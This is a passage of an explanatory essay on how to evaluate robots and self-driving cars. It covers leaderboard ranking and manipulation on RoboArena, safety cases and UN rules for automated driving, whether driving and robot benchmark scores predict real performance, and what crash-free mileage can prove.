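More data has not settled the order at the top. A Bradley–Terry model always produces a complete ranking, even when the evidence is weak. Badithela and colleagues found that the method behind the leaderboard ordered the second to fifth of seven policies differently after 5,106 runs than after 2,450. Their own method, AnyRank, leaves policies tied until the evidence separates them. After 5,106 runs, it still had five policies tied for first, with the other two clearly sixth and seventh.

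AnyRank builds on N-SCORE, and the two papers share several authors. Ranking seven policies takes 21 pairwise comparisons. If the tester wants at most a 10% chance of any mistake in the ranking, splitting that risk equally leaves less than 0.5% for each pair, and such strict tests need many trials. When a pair is settled, AnyRank gives its share of the risk to the undecided pairs and directs new trials to them. In the best case it needed about half as many trials as the equal split, but with five policies on synthetic data it saved less than a tenth of the trials.

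### Tuning to the test

The main objection to benchmarks is that developers tune their systems to them. The earlier example of ten equally good releases showed that picking the best score inflates it. Developers can also train on the test's own tasks or, as *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* points out, report only the benchmarks on which their model does well. A rising score may then overstate how much the robot has improved. Atreya and colleagues thought this less likely in robotics while policies still performed poorly, but they listed it among RoboArena's limitations, along with dishonest evaluators.

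Trouble appeared on RoboArena after about a year. In June 2026 Pertsch (2026), one of its creators, reported in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that there was some evidence of manipulation over the previous weeks and that the organisers had acted to protect the benchmark. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered to evaluate policies often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. The leaderboard now marks policies with few results.

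Unfinished evaluations matter because a team that recognises its own policy's movements could abandon the sessions it is losing. If a policy wins half its comparisons and the team drops one in five of the losses, the policy's recorded win rate rises to 56%. Teams also have a reason to volunteer as evaluators, since RoboArena's design gives evaluators credits to spend on testing their own policies.

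One defence is for a benchmark's organisers to run the tests themselves. The essay's writer helped to run a competition at Meta in which robots had to find household objects and move them. Teams submitted packaged code, which the organisers ran in simulated homes. About 60 teams entered, and the organisers briefly tried three entries in a real apartment. NVIDIA has also run its RoboLab simulation benchmark in-house, and says that its rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's. The writer considers this in-house approach close to a gold standard because outsiders can't submit their own runs. But it limits the number of entries, and NVIDIA's own policy ranked first on its benchmark.

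Organisers can also keep changing the tasks. RoboArena has no task list to memorise, because evaluators invent a new task each time. The manipulation of RoboArena concerned who completed the comparisons, which new tasks do not prevent. New tasks also make it hard to tell why a policy fails, since a tester studying the effect of moving one camera has to keep everything else the same. Atreya and colleagues therefore recommend smaller, targeted tests alongside RoboArena.

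Deliberate perturbation meets that need. Yang and colleagues propose taking a standard task and varying the positions and number of objects, surface textures, lighting and camera position. A policy tuned to the published scene will do well there but fail when the lamp moves, and the drop in score roughly measures the tuning. Their paper sets out a plan but reports no results. Developers could also tune to the perturbations, but a policy that does well across a wide range of lighting has an ability customers need.

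Tuning software to a test does less harm when the test covers a known danger. If a developer keeps changing the software until the car stays still after hitting a dummy, at every speed, angle and light level in a wide range, the test has served its purpose. The score is misleading if someone treats it as the car's success rate in situations the test didn't cover.

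## The case for a safety argument before release

Many safety engineers think test scores and test miles together are not enough to justify releasing a driverless car, because the miles are usually too few to show how often the car would kill someone. They want the developer to explain in writing, before release, why the remaining risk is acceptable.

Philip Koopman, the engineer who reconstructed the Cruise collision, is a prominent advocate of this view. He led the drafting of UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020. Developers who follow it must produce a safety case, but the standard sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular technology.

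ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers harm a system causes while all its parts work as designed. Carmakers already had ISO 26262, a standard for broken hardware and software bugs, which takes the specification as given. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of potholes. If the specification doesn't say the car should slow down for them, engineers following ISO 26262 will never assess what happens when the car fails to. ISO 21448 is meant to close that gap. It also covers the Cruise collision, since Exponent found that each part of the car had worked roughly as designed.

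### Building a safety case

A safety case starts from a claim about the whole system, splits it into sub-claims that engineers can check, and attaches evidence to each. It also lists the assumptions under which the evidence supports the claim. For a robotaxi at pedestrian crossings, part of one might look like this:

| Part of the safety case | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians at crossings in its service area |
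| Sub-claims | It detects them early enough to stop; it gives way to them; its brakes stop it within the distance the software expects |
| Evidence for detection | In 1,000 recorded encounters, the three sensors missed the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times |
| Assumption | One sensor's misses do not make another's more likely |
| Safety performance indicator | Encounters in which two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian |
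| Threshold | Five in 100,000 encounters |

The sensor figures come from an illustration by Werling and colleagues. Their car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect the pedestrian, so one sensor's mistake can cause neither a collision nor a needless emergency stop. Zero misses in 1,000 encounters do not prove that a sensor never misses. The authors' method therefore adds one to the misses and two to the encounters, which gives miss rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is then about

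(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) / 1,002² ≈ 0.000011

or one encounter in about 91,000. A team that tested the whole car without looking inside it would need about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate. Knowing the design cuts the testing by a factor of about 100.

The saving depends on the assumption. Suppose the sensors miss almost nobody in clear weather, but one encounter in a hundred happens in fog, where each sensor misses one pedestrian in ten. Each sensor still misses about one pedestrian in 1,000 overall, which fits the test results. But the misses now mostly happen in fog, so two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian about once in 3,600 encounters, 25 times as often as the safety case allows.

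Records from service can expose this. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) describes safety performance indicators as measures that engineers attach to claims to check whether the underlying assumptions hold. If the detection claim is right, 100,000 encounters should produce about one double miss, and five or more would occur by chance in fewer than 1% of such batches. If fog is causing the sensors to fail, the developer should expect 28 double misses, and would see the fifth after about 18,000 encounters. Many of those pedestrians would be unharmed, because a late detection often leaves time for hard braking, so the indicator can warn the developer before the car hits anyone.

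Counting the misses is difficult because a car cannot log a pedestrian it has not detected. The developer can search the recordings afterwards for people who came into plain view only at close range, and check which sensors should have picked them up earlier. Schubert and colleagues also suggest proxies that the car can track while driving, such as weather, time of day, speed and how much several versions of its perception model disagree, although disagreement will not reveal a pedestrian whom every version misses.

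When the count reaches five, the developer can no longer rely on the detection sub-claim, even if nobody has been hurt. The developer has to reduce the risk at once, for example by keeping cars out of fog. Engineers then look for the assumption that failed, change the system or the argument, and have the revised case reviewed before lifting the restriction. Raising the threshold instead would change the claim. A developer who raises it enough to allow for the fog accepts 25 times as many missed pedestrians, and must show that the claim about the whole car still holds.

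The same structure works for robots. A hospital might accept a delivery robot on the claim that it never blocks a corridor in an emergency, then check the claim by counting how often staff have to push it aside.

### BMW's motorway system

Werling and colleagues describe the framework that BMW used to develop Personal Pilot L3 and win approval for it. It is a Level 3 system on the industry's scale of automation, so the car drives itself within set limits and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. It worked in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. If the driver did not respond to a request to take over, the car would stop in its lane.

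The framework begins with a risk target, the positive risk balance, which requires injuries to be rarer on average with the system than with human driving. Werling and colleagues set a limit for each of three levels of injury: any injury, severe or worse, and fatal. The system's rate must be lower than the human rate by a safety factor greater than one. In an example with made-up figures, a billion hours of manual driving produce 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths, so the limit for severe or fatal injuries is 0.15 per million hours before the safety factor is applied. The system's rate excludes crashes that other road users cause and that the system could not have prevented, so the comparison is fair only if the human rate excludes the same kind of crash.

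The engineers then list hazardous scenarios and estimate the risk from each. For a sudden event, such as a slower car cutting in, the basic calculation is

injury rate = rate of the scenario × chance of a wrong response × chance of a collision × chance of injury

Data from customers' cars show how often each scenario occurs, sensor tests show how often and how badly the sensors err, and accident statistics and crash simulations show how collisions injure people. For the riskier scenarios, a computer simulates many thousands of random combinations of speed, distance and sensor error. The engineers compare some of these cases with the behaviour of the real car. The paper also recommends keeping the validation data away from the developers so that they can't tune the system to it.

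In one worked example, something blocks part of the lane about once in 50 hours. Simulation gives an estimated 5.6 in 100,000 chance of a severe or fatal injury each time, or about 1.1 per million hours. That is more than seven times the risk budget for all scenarios combined. Reacting faster would have required less filtering of the sensor signals and caused more false braking. A lower top speed would have made the system available too rarely. Fleet data showed that the obstructions came from congestion in the next lane, so before release the engineers limited how much faster the car could go than traffic in that lane.

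Werling and colleagues accept that they may have overlooked a scenario and that traffic may change, perhaps because of automated cars themselves, so they describe how to monitor the customer fleet. In their example, a dedicated team works around the clock to analyse every minimal risk manoeuvre, because they count frequent manoeuvres of this kind as a danger in themselves in their risk assessment. If unexpected clusters appear in a region or on a stretch of road, preset criteria require BMW to shut the system down there immediately. Werling and colleagues report that the system was operating within expected norms, but they give no counts that outsiders could check.

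BMW has since dropped the system from its 7 Series with the spring 2026 facelift. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) attributes the decision to high cost and the few situations in which the technology works. The option cost €5,110 in Germany and did not work in construction zones, in rain or below 3°C, according to BMWBLOG. These narrow limits kept the safety argument manageable but gave customers little reason to pay for the system.

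### The UN method and the rules now in place

The UN's method of assessing automated driving includes an audit of the manufacturer's safety procedures as well as simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring in service. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) explain in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* that the simulations, track tests and road tests all draw on the same set of scenarios, which describe what the vehicle may meet within its operational design domain. The physical tests also show whether the simulation can be trusted.

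An authority can check some requirements with a test alone, but others also need an argument from the manufacturer. Op den Camp and de Gelder take examples from the UN's earlier rules for automated lane keeping, which also applied to BMW's system. An authority can measure whether a car keeps a minimum following distance. A rule against foreseeable and preventable collisions is harder to check, because the manufacturer must argue which collisions are foreseeable and which ones a competent driver could prevent. A third rule sets no numerical limit and requires only that the car aim to keep a steady path, so as not to confuse other road users.

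The rules that the UN forum adopted in June 2026 centre on the safety case. The law firm Sidley summarised the draft in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The draft sets qualitative duties, such as a ban on driving that causes a collision, but no numerical performance requirements. Authorities may ask for demonstrations or extra tests. After release, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up on serious ones within a short period and describe broader trends regularly.

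These rules exist in identical versions under two treaties, and neither version yet binds manufacturers everywhere. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. Under that agreement, a manufacturer can sell a vehicle made in one member country in the others without further checks. A UN official expects the 1958 version to take effect in January 2027, when the period for objections ends. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no such mutual recognition, and each country decides what to put into its own law. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text. China told the UN working party that its national rules would build on the draft and add detail, according to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

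The European Commission's 2022 approval rules require manufacturers to document that an automated driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios throughout its life, and to run a safety management system. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers and makes an authorised company responsible for how its vehicles drive. The government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

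Delivery robots fit poorly into this framework. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN's expert groups concluded that the robots may need their own vehicle category.

### Testing on people who have not agreed

Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but the pedestrians around it have not consented to the risk. Patients in a medical trial give consent, and a committee reviews the trial beforehand. Nobody can ask a whole city for consent, so advance review matters more. On this argument, a developer should not put bystanders at risk to find a fault that it could have found on a test track or by analysis.

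The argument is strongest for faults that a careful team could foresee. It is not hard to imagine that a car might move off again after hitting someone, even though Cruise staff thought the particular sequence that led to the dragging was absurd.

In a Consumer Reports survey (2026), 68% of US adults said that safety standards should be stricter for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones, and 3% said they should be less strict. The survey also found that 79% supported a "vision test" to show that the vehicle detects people and objects as well as a human driver would. A survey is no substitute for the consent of the person at the crossing, but this one weakens any claim that the public has tacitly accepted looser rules.

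The main reply is that bystanders have not agreed to the risk from human drivers either, and that delay leads to more deaths if the automated system is safer. Suppose human drivers kill 12 people in every billion miles on certain roads and an automated fleet would kill 9. A mature fleet driving ten billion miles a year would save 30 lives a year. If extra safety work pushed back the whole rollout by six months, about 15 more people would die. The same is true if the delay comes during a tiny pilot, since every later stage moves back too.

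That calculation treats the figure of 9 as known, but before release it is a forecast. The developer has to show in the safety case why 9 is more likely than 20. An average can also hide who bears the risk, because a fleet could save many vehicle occupants while killing more pedestrians. Releasing early may not even save time. Cruise, for example, lost its driverless permit after one collision and never recovered its business.

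The reply is a good argument against waiting for a faultless system, but BMW's target requires only fewer injuries than human driving, with some margin. People who accept such a target can still disagree about how much evidence a developer needs before the first driverless trip, and the consequences of delay matter to that choice.

### Objections to safety cases

The developer writes its own safety case, and Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The risk is greatest in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly steps in after deployment. European authorities have to approve a vehicle before sale, so someone outside the company can reject the safety case. But they rely heavily on the developer's data and have no numerical standard for a competent driver. Op den Camp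 and de Gelder describe one attempt to derive such standards from expert assessors' ratings of human driving. So far it covers only following distances on highways.

Engineers assigned to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. An independent adviser also missed the problem.

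Advocates reply that a good safety case states what would prove it wrong. A threshold of five double misses, fixed before release, is harder to explain away than a general promise to monitor safety. But the developer still chooses what to count, and could choose indicators that rarely change. An outside reviewer therefore needs to ask which assumption would do the most damage if it were false, and whether the fleet's data would show that it was false.

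The hardest objection is that a safety argument cannot cover a hazard the developer has not thought of. Werling and colleagues concede that no method they know of can claim a complete list. They reduce the problem by describing hazards according to what the vehicle does, whatever the cause. "The car moves while a person is underneath it" covers the Cruise collision without anyone having to foresee that a Nissan would hit the pedestrian first. This approach also keeps the list short, because engineers can leave causes such as rain, glare and software bugs for later analysis.

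For hazards that nobody predicted, advocates rely on monitoring. If the count of minimal risk manoeuvres rises, the developer can restrict the system before it knows the cause. This concedes part of the case for field feedback, since developers will still discover some hazards on public roads. Monitoring also works only for hazards that show signs of trouble before they cause harm. Software that classifies impacts, like the software that misread Cruise's collision, is tested in real conditions only when a car hits something. An otherwise safe fleet will have few collisions, so the developer has to stage them to test the software.

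## How well benchmark scores predict performance in use

A developer who uses a benchmark score to decide on a release assumes that the score predicts how the system will perform in use. Researchers have mostly tested easier predictions, which don't involve machines in paid service. They have checked whether driving systems' scores on recorded data predict their scores in a simulator, and whether robots' scores in a simulator predict results on a real robot in a laboratory.

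### Why open-loop driving scores mislead

The traditional open-loop score for a self-driving car is displacement error. The planner, the software that chooses the car's path, proposes positions for the next few seconds, and the score is their average distance from the human driver's recorded positions.

When a planner's error is measured as its distance from the human driver's path, good driving can score badly, because the human's path is usually one of several good ones. If the driver stayed in lane behind a slow van, a planner that moves into an empty lane 3.5 metres to the left may drive well and still have an error of up to 3.5 metres. A planner that follows the driver's path half a metre too far to the right has an error of only half a metre, even if it hits a cyclist. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists what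 the measure often misses, including progress along the route, traffic rules and recovery from the planner's own mistakes.

A planner can score well without any data about the road. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 result on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. A simple neural network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the leading planners. This makes sense because a car travelling at 10 metres per second will usually be about 30 metres further on three seconds later, and the rare scenes in which somebody steps into the road hardly change the average score.

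Open-loop tests also hide compounding error, the same build-up of mistakes that affects robots trained by imitation. Suppose a planner makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 1,000 wrong while the situation resembles its training data. A 30-second recording contains 300 decisions, so the tester expects 0.3 mistakes. If the same planner drives the car, then in the worst case every decision after its first mistake is wrong too. If ε is the chance of a first mistake at each decision and T is the number of decisions, the expected number of wrong decisions is about

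εT² / 2 = 0.001 × 300² / 2 = 45

The exact figure is 41, slightly less than the formula gives. Both figures are more than a hundred times the open-loop count. If the drive lasts twice as long, the open-loop count doubles and the closed-loop count nearly quadruples.

Planners can often recover from errors. According to Guan and colleagues, the developers of the planner ChauffeurNet added artificial disturbances to its training to teach it to recover. Open-loop scores don't measure this ability, and in a 2023 planning competition on the nuPlan benchmark, the best open-loop entry did poorly in closed-loop simulation, where it had to control the car.

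### The NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores

NAVSIM, a benchmark from 2024, drops the comparison with the human's path. The planner proposes a four-second path through a recorded scene, and the software works out what would happen if the car followed it. The score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC whether it stays on the drivable area. TTC measures whether it keeps a safe time gap to a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. Each runs from 0 to 1, and researchers report them as percentages. Because the score multiplies the other terms by NC and DAC, a planner that drives off the road scores zero for that scene. An otherwise perfect planner that makes 5% less progress loses about two points. A second version of the score adds traffic lights, driving direction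 and lane keeping, and does not penalize the planner for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke.

NAVSIM is still an open-loop test, because the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does. If the planner cuts in front of another car, that car will not brake or swerve.

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test. The planner drives 220 short routes, covering 44 kinds of situation, in a simulator called CARLA, where other vehicles react to it. On each route,

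route score = percentage of route completed × penalty for each infraction

The penalty factors include 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A planner that completes the route but hits a vehicle and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. The Driving Score is the average over all routes.

A planner's score can depend on the rules for slow driving. The older CARLA rules multiply the score by 0.70 for each slow-driving infraction, so two infractions lower it about as much as hitting a pedestrian. Bench2Drive's own rules report slow driving separately and allow more time. One planner, Hydra-NeXt, scored 65.89 under the older CARLA rules and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's.

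### What eight planners show

Wang and colleagues at Bosch collected published results for 15 planners and compared how different tests ranked them. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Lower displacement error is better, so a useful displacement measure would have a correlation near −1 with the Driving Score. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 for seven planners under the older CARLA rules, which could easily be due to chance. The figures in their table give −0.14. Without TCP, which came last on both measures, the correlation is +0.37, which would mean that planners with larger errors drove slightly better. UniAD had the smallest error of the seven and the second-worst Driving Score.

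NAVSIM did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across the eight planners that had both a NAVSIM score and a Driving Score under Bench2Drive's own rules. Only three of the 28 pairs of planners ranked differently on the two benchmarks. But with only eight planners, a rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.5 to 0.98. The planners also differed in their sensors, network size and training data, and Wang and colleagues note that a single planner's Driving Score can vary by about five points between runs.

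The sample is also too small to show which parts of the NAVSIM score matter. Multiplying only NC, DAC and EP gave the same correlation of 0.90, as did adding DAC and EP.

The collision score, NC, had a correlation of 0.45 with the Driving Score, compared with 0.83 for progress. All eight planners had collision scores between 97.8 and 99.5, so tiny differences decided their order, and Bench2Drive gives a lot of weight to finishing the route. With only eight planners, the gap between the two correlations could also be chance. The result therefore doesn't show that avoiding collisions matters less on the road.

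SafeDrive, a planner designed for careful driving, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, behind the planners Hydra-NeXt and VADv2. Wang and colleagues think its caution led to penalties for slow driving and running out of time. Their figures don't fit this explanation well. SafeDrive scored higher on progress than both planners that overtook it (84.3 against 81.8 and 82.3), and the comparison used rules that leave slow driving out of the score. SafeDrive also beat both planners on collisions, drivable area and time to collision, so it would rank above them under any weighting of these scores. The difference may come from something that a four-second path doesn't measure, such as how the planner copes with traffic that reacts to it.

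Compounding error may also play a part. Wang and colleagues suggest that a car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses little on NAVSIM, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, wait through the red and fall further behind. They did not test this explanation.

The relationship may be more dependable within one family of models. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo technical report from 2025 that compared versions of one model design as the company increased data and training compute. The error on recorded data and the rate of closed-loop failures followed curves of the same form,

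η(C) = aCᵇ + K

where η is the error or failure rate, C is the training compute, b is a negative number and K is a floor that more compute can't remove. If b were −0.5, for example, four times the compute would halve the part of the failure rate above the floor. A company that trains ever larger versions of one design can therefore use a cheap open-loop measure to forecast closed-loop gains. The relationship breaks down between different designs, so a regulator could not use it to compare two companies.

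All of this evidence compares one test with another. Given the 0.90 correlation between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a planner that does well on recorded scenes will probably do well in CARLA, but the correlation doesn't measure how often that planner would crash on a public road.

### From simulated robots to real ones

A failed grasp in a laboratory does little harm, so robotics researchers can compare simulators with real machines directly. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to build a simulated copy of a real scene from a short video. Software reconstructs the scene in three dimensions, so the robot's simulated cameras produce images close to photographs, and a physics engine moves the objects. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in all.

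The researchers copied six real scenes at two institutions, with tasks such as stacking blocks and putting tape in a container. They ran each of four general-purpose policies 20 times in each real scene and 50 times in its copy, and scored how much of the task the robot completed. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line, averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene.

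They also measured how serious the ranking mistakes were. For each policy, they found the largest gap in real-world performance between it and any policy that the simulator had wrongly ranked above or below it, then averaged these gaps. Zero means a perfect ranking. A learned video model that predicts what the robot's cameras would see scored 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its mistakes involved policies that clearly differed on the real robot.

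The good result for PolaRiS depended on extra training for the policies. The simulated images differed slightly from real ones, and without this training the correlation was too low to rank the policies. When Jain and colleagues gave a policy real camera images while the simulator calculated the robot's movements, its performance didn't fall. When they gave it simulated images while a real robot moved, performance fell by about 25%. They therefore trained every policy briefly on about 350 demonstrations from 15 other simulated scenes, mixed with its original data. This raised the correlation, but the policy in the simulator was no longer exactly the one that had run on the real robot, and too much extra training lowered the correlation again.

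Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) did without such training in *RoboLab*. They tested five policies trained for use on real robots, running each policy ten times on each of 120 simulated tabletop tasks. Success rates ranged from 3.4% to 28.0%. Four of the policies also had ratings from RoboArena, the distributed test on real robots, and their order was the same in both. Four policies would match in order by chance one time in 24.

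X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) gives a correlation between simulated and real scores of 0.84 for partial progress and 0.74 for complete success. Both figures come from one policy, the company's own, on eight tasks. They therefore show how well the simulator predicts which tasks that policy will do worse on, but not whether it can rank different policies.

| Test | What the researchers compared | Correlation with real results |
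|---|---|---|
| PolaRiS | 4 policies in 6 paired scenes | 0.9 on average, 0.81 in the worst scene |
| RoboLab | 4 policies on 120 simulated tasks, against their RoboArena ratings | 1.00 for rank, 0.68 for a straight line |
| X2Real | 1 policy on 8 tasks | 0.74 for success, 0.84 for progress |

On five easier tasks, X2Real's correlations rose to 0.96 for success and 0.99 for progress. But similar scores sometimes came from different behaviour. The real robot put a spoon in a bowl every time, picking it up at the first attempt. The simulated robot succeeded 80% of the time, but typically only after repeated attempts to grasp the spoon. The robot placed a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts and in none of the simulated ones. The legs of the simulated glasses could fold after a failed attempt, and the policy could not handle this.

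X Square Robot had matched the simulated arm's movements to the real arm's to within millimetres, so accurate movement was evidently not enough. Jain and colleagues warn that their scenes cover only a small part of what RoboArena tests, so a correlation measured on rigid blocks and cups may not hold for folding laundry.

### Small changes to a familiar test

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark on which many robot policies score above 90%. Jain and colleagues trained their policies on it and ran each one 4,500 times. Nearly all scored between 90% and 95%, though the same policies ranged from poor to good on the real robot.

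Several groups have since changed LIBERO slightly to see what happens. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models under seven kinds of change. These are the success rates of four of them:

| Model | Original test | Camera moved | Robot starts in another pose | Lighting changed | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% |
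| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 80.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 73.0% | 67.7% |

π0-FAST had the lowest score of the four on the original test and the highest with the camera moved. A customer whose cameras get bumped would choose badly from the original scores.

Rewording the instructions had less effect than most other changes. To test whether this was because the models understood language well, Fei and colleagues removed the instructions altogether. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, and its performance dropped significantly only on the longest tasks. When the researchers instead asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce in place of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero and the robot tended to carry out the original task, apparently because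 the model had learned which movement went with which scene.

Newer models may be more robust. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the model ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of standard LIBERO runs and, without further training, 80.03% of 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants.

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only the robot's set-up, including the camera mounts, the calibration, the control rate and the wear on the gripper pads. It tested nine models in 210 conditions, with 500 runs of each. For the eight models tested on all the tasks, average success was 93.2% with the standard set-up, 91.4% after the smallest changes, 76.7% after the middle level of changes and 50.9% after the largest. Changes to the camera's angle ranged from 2 to 25 degrees.

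X-VLA had the highest standard test score of the eight models, 97.6%, but ranked sixth when Cui and colleagues averaged over all the changes. π0.5, which ranked first under the changes, had scored 96.9% on the standard test. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), two models tied at 95.00% on the standard test but differed by 7.71 points across 22 kinds of disturbance.

Training on varied images helped with some problems and not others. Cui and colleagues compared the ordinary version of OpenVLA-OFT with one trained on LIBERO-Plus's changes. When they turned the camera, the version trained on those changes did better (86.7% against 70.1%). When they miscalibrated the robot so that every movement went in a slightly wrong direction, the two versions did about equally badly (66.3% and 67.3%). A developer who adds visual variety to the training data and sees the benchmark score rise may still have a robot that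 fails when its calibration drifts.

These studies all took place in simulation, and they don't show how often cameras get bumped in a real warehouse. That frequency matters a great deal. Suppose a robot failed at the average rates that Cui and colleagues found, which were 6.8% with the standard set-up, 23.3% at the middle level of change and 49.1% at the highest. At a well-maintained site, where those conditions held for 95%, 4% and 1% of uses, it would fail in

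0.95 × 6.8% + 0.04 × 23.3% + 0.01 × 49.1% ≈ 7.9%

of uses. At a neglected site, with shares of 50%, 40% and 10%, it would fail in about 17.6%. A benchmark can supply the failure rate under each condition, but the developer needs field records to know how common each condition is.

### Ranking systems and predicting failure rates

A benchmark can rank systems perfectly and still give the wrong failure rate for every one of them. Suppose a developer tests three releases of a warehouse robot on a benchmark and then puts each into service for 1,000 uses a day:

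| Release | Failure rate on the benchmark | Failure rate in service | Expected failures a day | Actual failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1% | 1 | 10 |
| B | 0.2% | 2% | 2 | 20 |
| C | 0.4% | 4% | 4 | 40 |

The benchmark ranks the releases correctly, with rank and Pearson correlations of exactly 1, but every release fails ten times as often in use as the benchmark predicts. A customer who wants 99.9% success would accept release A based on its benchmark score and then have ten stoppages a day. Neither correlation reflects this error, because multiplying every failure rate by ten leaves both unchanged.

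A developer can choose between two releases using a ranking, but needs an absolute rate to decide whether either is good enough to ship or to check a safety target, such as causing fewer injuries than human drivers. RoboLab's comparison with RoboArena can't supply that rate, because RoboArena's ratings come from head-to-head comparisons and are not success rates. PolaRiS has real scores, but 20 real runs per scene are far too few to check a low failure rate. A robot that fails 1% of the time would get through 20 runs without a failure 82% of the time, compared with 98% for one that fails 0.1% of the time.

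The X2Real results suggest that the error may vary a lot from task to task. If it were always a factor of ten, the developer could measure it once and correct for it. In simulation, the policy failed 20% of the time on the spoon task, where the real robot never failed, and 100% of the time on the glasses task, where the real robot failed 30% of the time. Both simulated rates overstate how often the robot fails, whereas LIBERO's high scores made poor policies look good.

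Even the ranking results may be less useful than they seem, because systems that differ widely are easy to rank. In RoboLab's simulator, the best policy succeeded about eight times as often as the worst. A company improving a product is more likely to be choosing between releases that succeed 98.5% and 99% of the time, and none of these studies shows that a simulator can correctly rank policies that similar.

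The best evidence would be published benchmark scores for frozen releases, each paired with the same release's failure rate in paid service. Developers would also have to publish the number of uses, their definition of failure and how often people stepped in. The pairs should cover several releases and sites, including withdrawn releases, because publishing only successes would make a benchmark look like a better predictor than it is.

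Comparing robots' benchmark scores with their failure rates in use would not take long. At 1,000 uses a day and a 1% failure rate, ten days would produce about 100 failures, enough to measure the rate to within about a fifth either way. Robotaxi crashes are much rarer, so the same comparison would need far more driving.

None of the driving or robot studies above includes such a pair. DYNA Robotics' trial and service figures for its folding robots come close, but they measure different things. Companies that run fleets presumably have both a test score and a service record for every release, so they could publish the comparison without a new experiment.

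## What mileage and crash records can prove

A fleet's safety record consists of the miles it has driven and the number of events such as crashes, few of which are serious. A fleet that has driven ten million miles without killing anyone may still have a death rate far above that of human drivers. The mileage can be used to calculate how high that rate could plausibly be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet causes deaths at a constant average rate of λ per mile, and each death is independent of the others. The chance of no deaths in n miles is then e^(−λn). The higher the rate, the more surprising a clean record would be. Statisticians by convention reject any rate at which so clean a record would occur less than 5% of the time. Setting

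e^(−λn) = 0.05

gives λn = ln 20, or almost exactly 3. After n miles without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n. Ten million clean miles rule out only rates above 30 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about 27 times the US average.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, used the same reasoning to ask how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove themselves. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that it is no worse, a fleet needs

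n = 3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so for them the same calculation gives only about 3.9 million miles.

The blog Driverless Future objected that RAND should have counted fatal crashes rather than deaths, because deaths are not independent of one another when one crash can kill several people. Counting crashes raises the figure only slightly, to 291 million miles.

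A clean record is also a harsh test. A fleet that really was 20% safer than human drivers would expect 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles, and would have only a 9% chance of getting through without one. Each death raises the number of miles needed to show that the fleet is no worse than human drivers:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 1.3 years |
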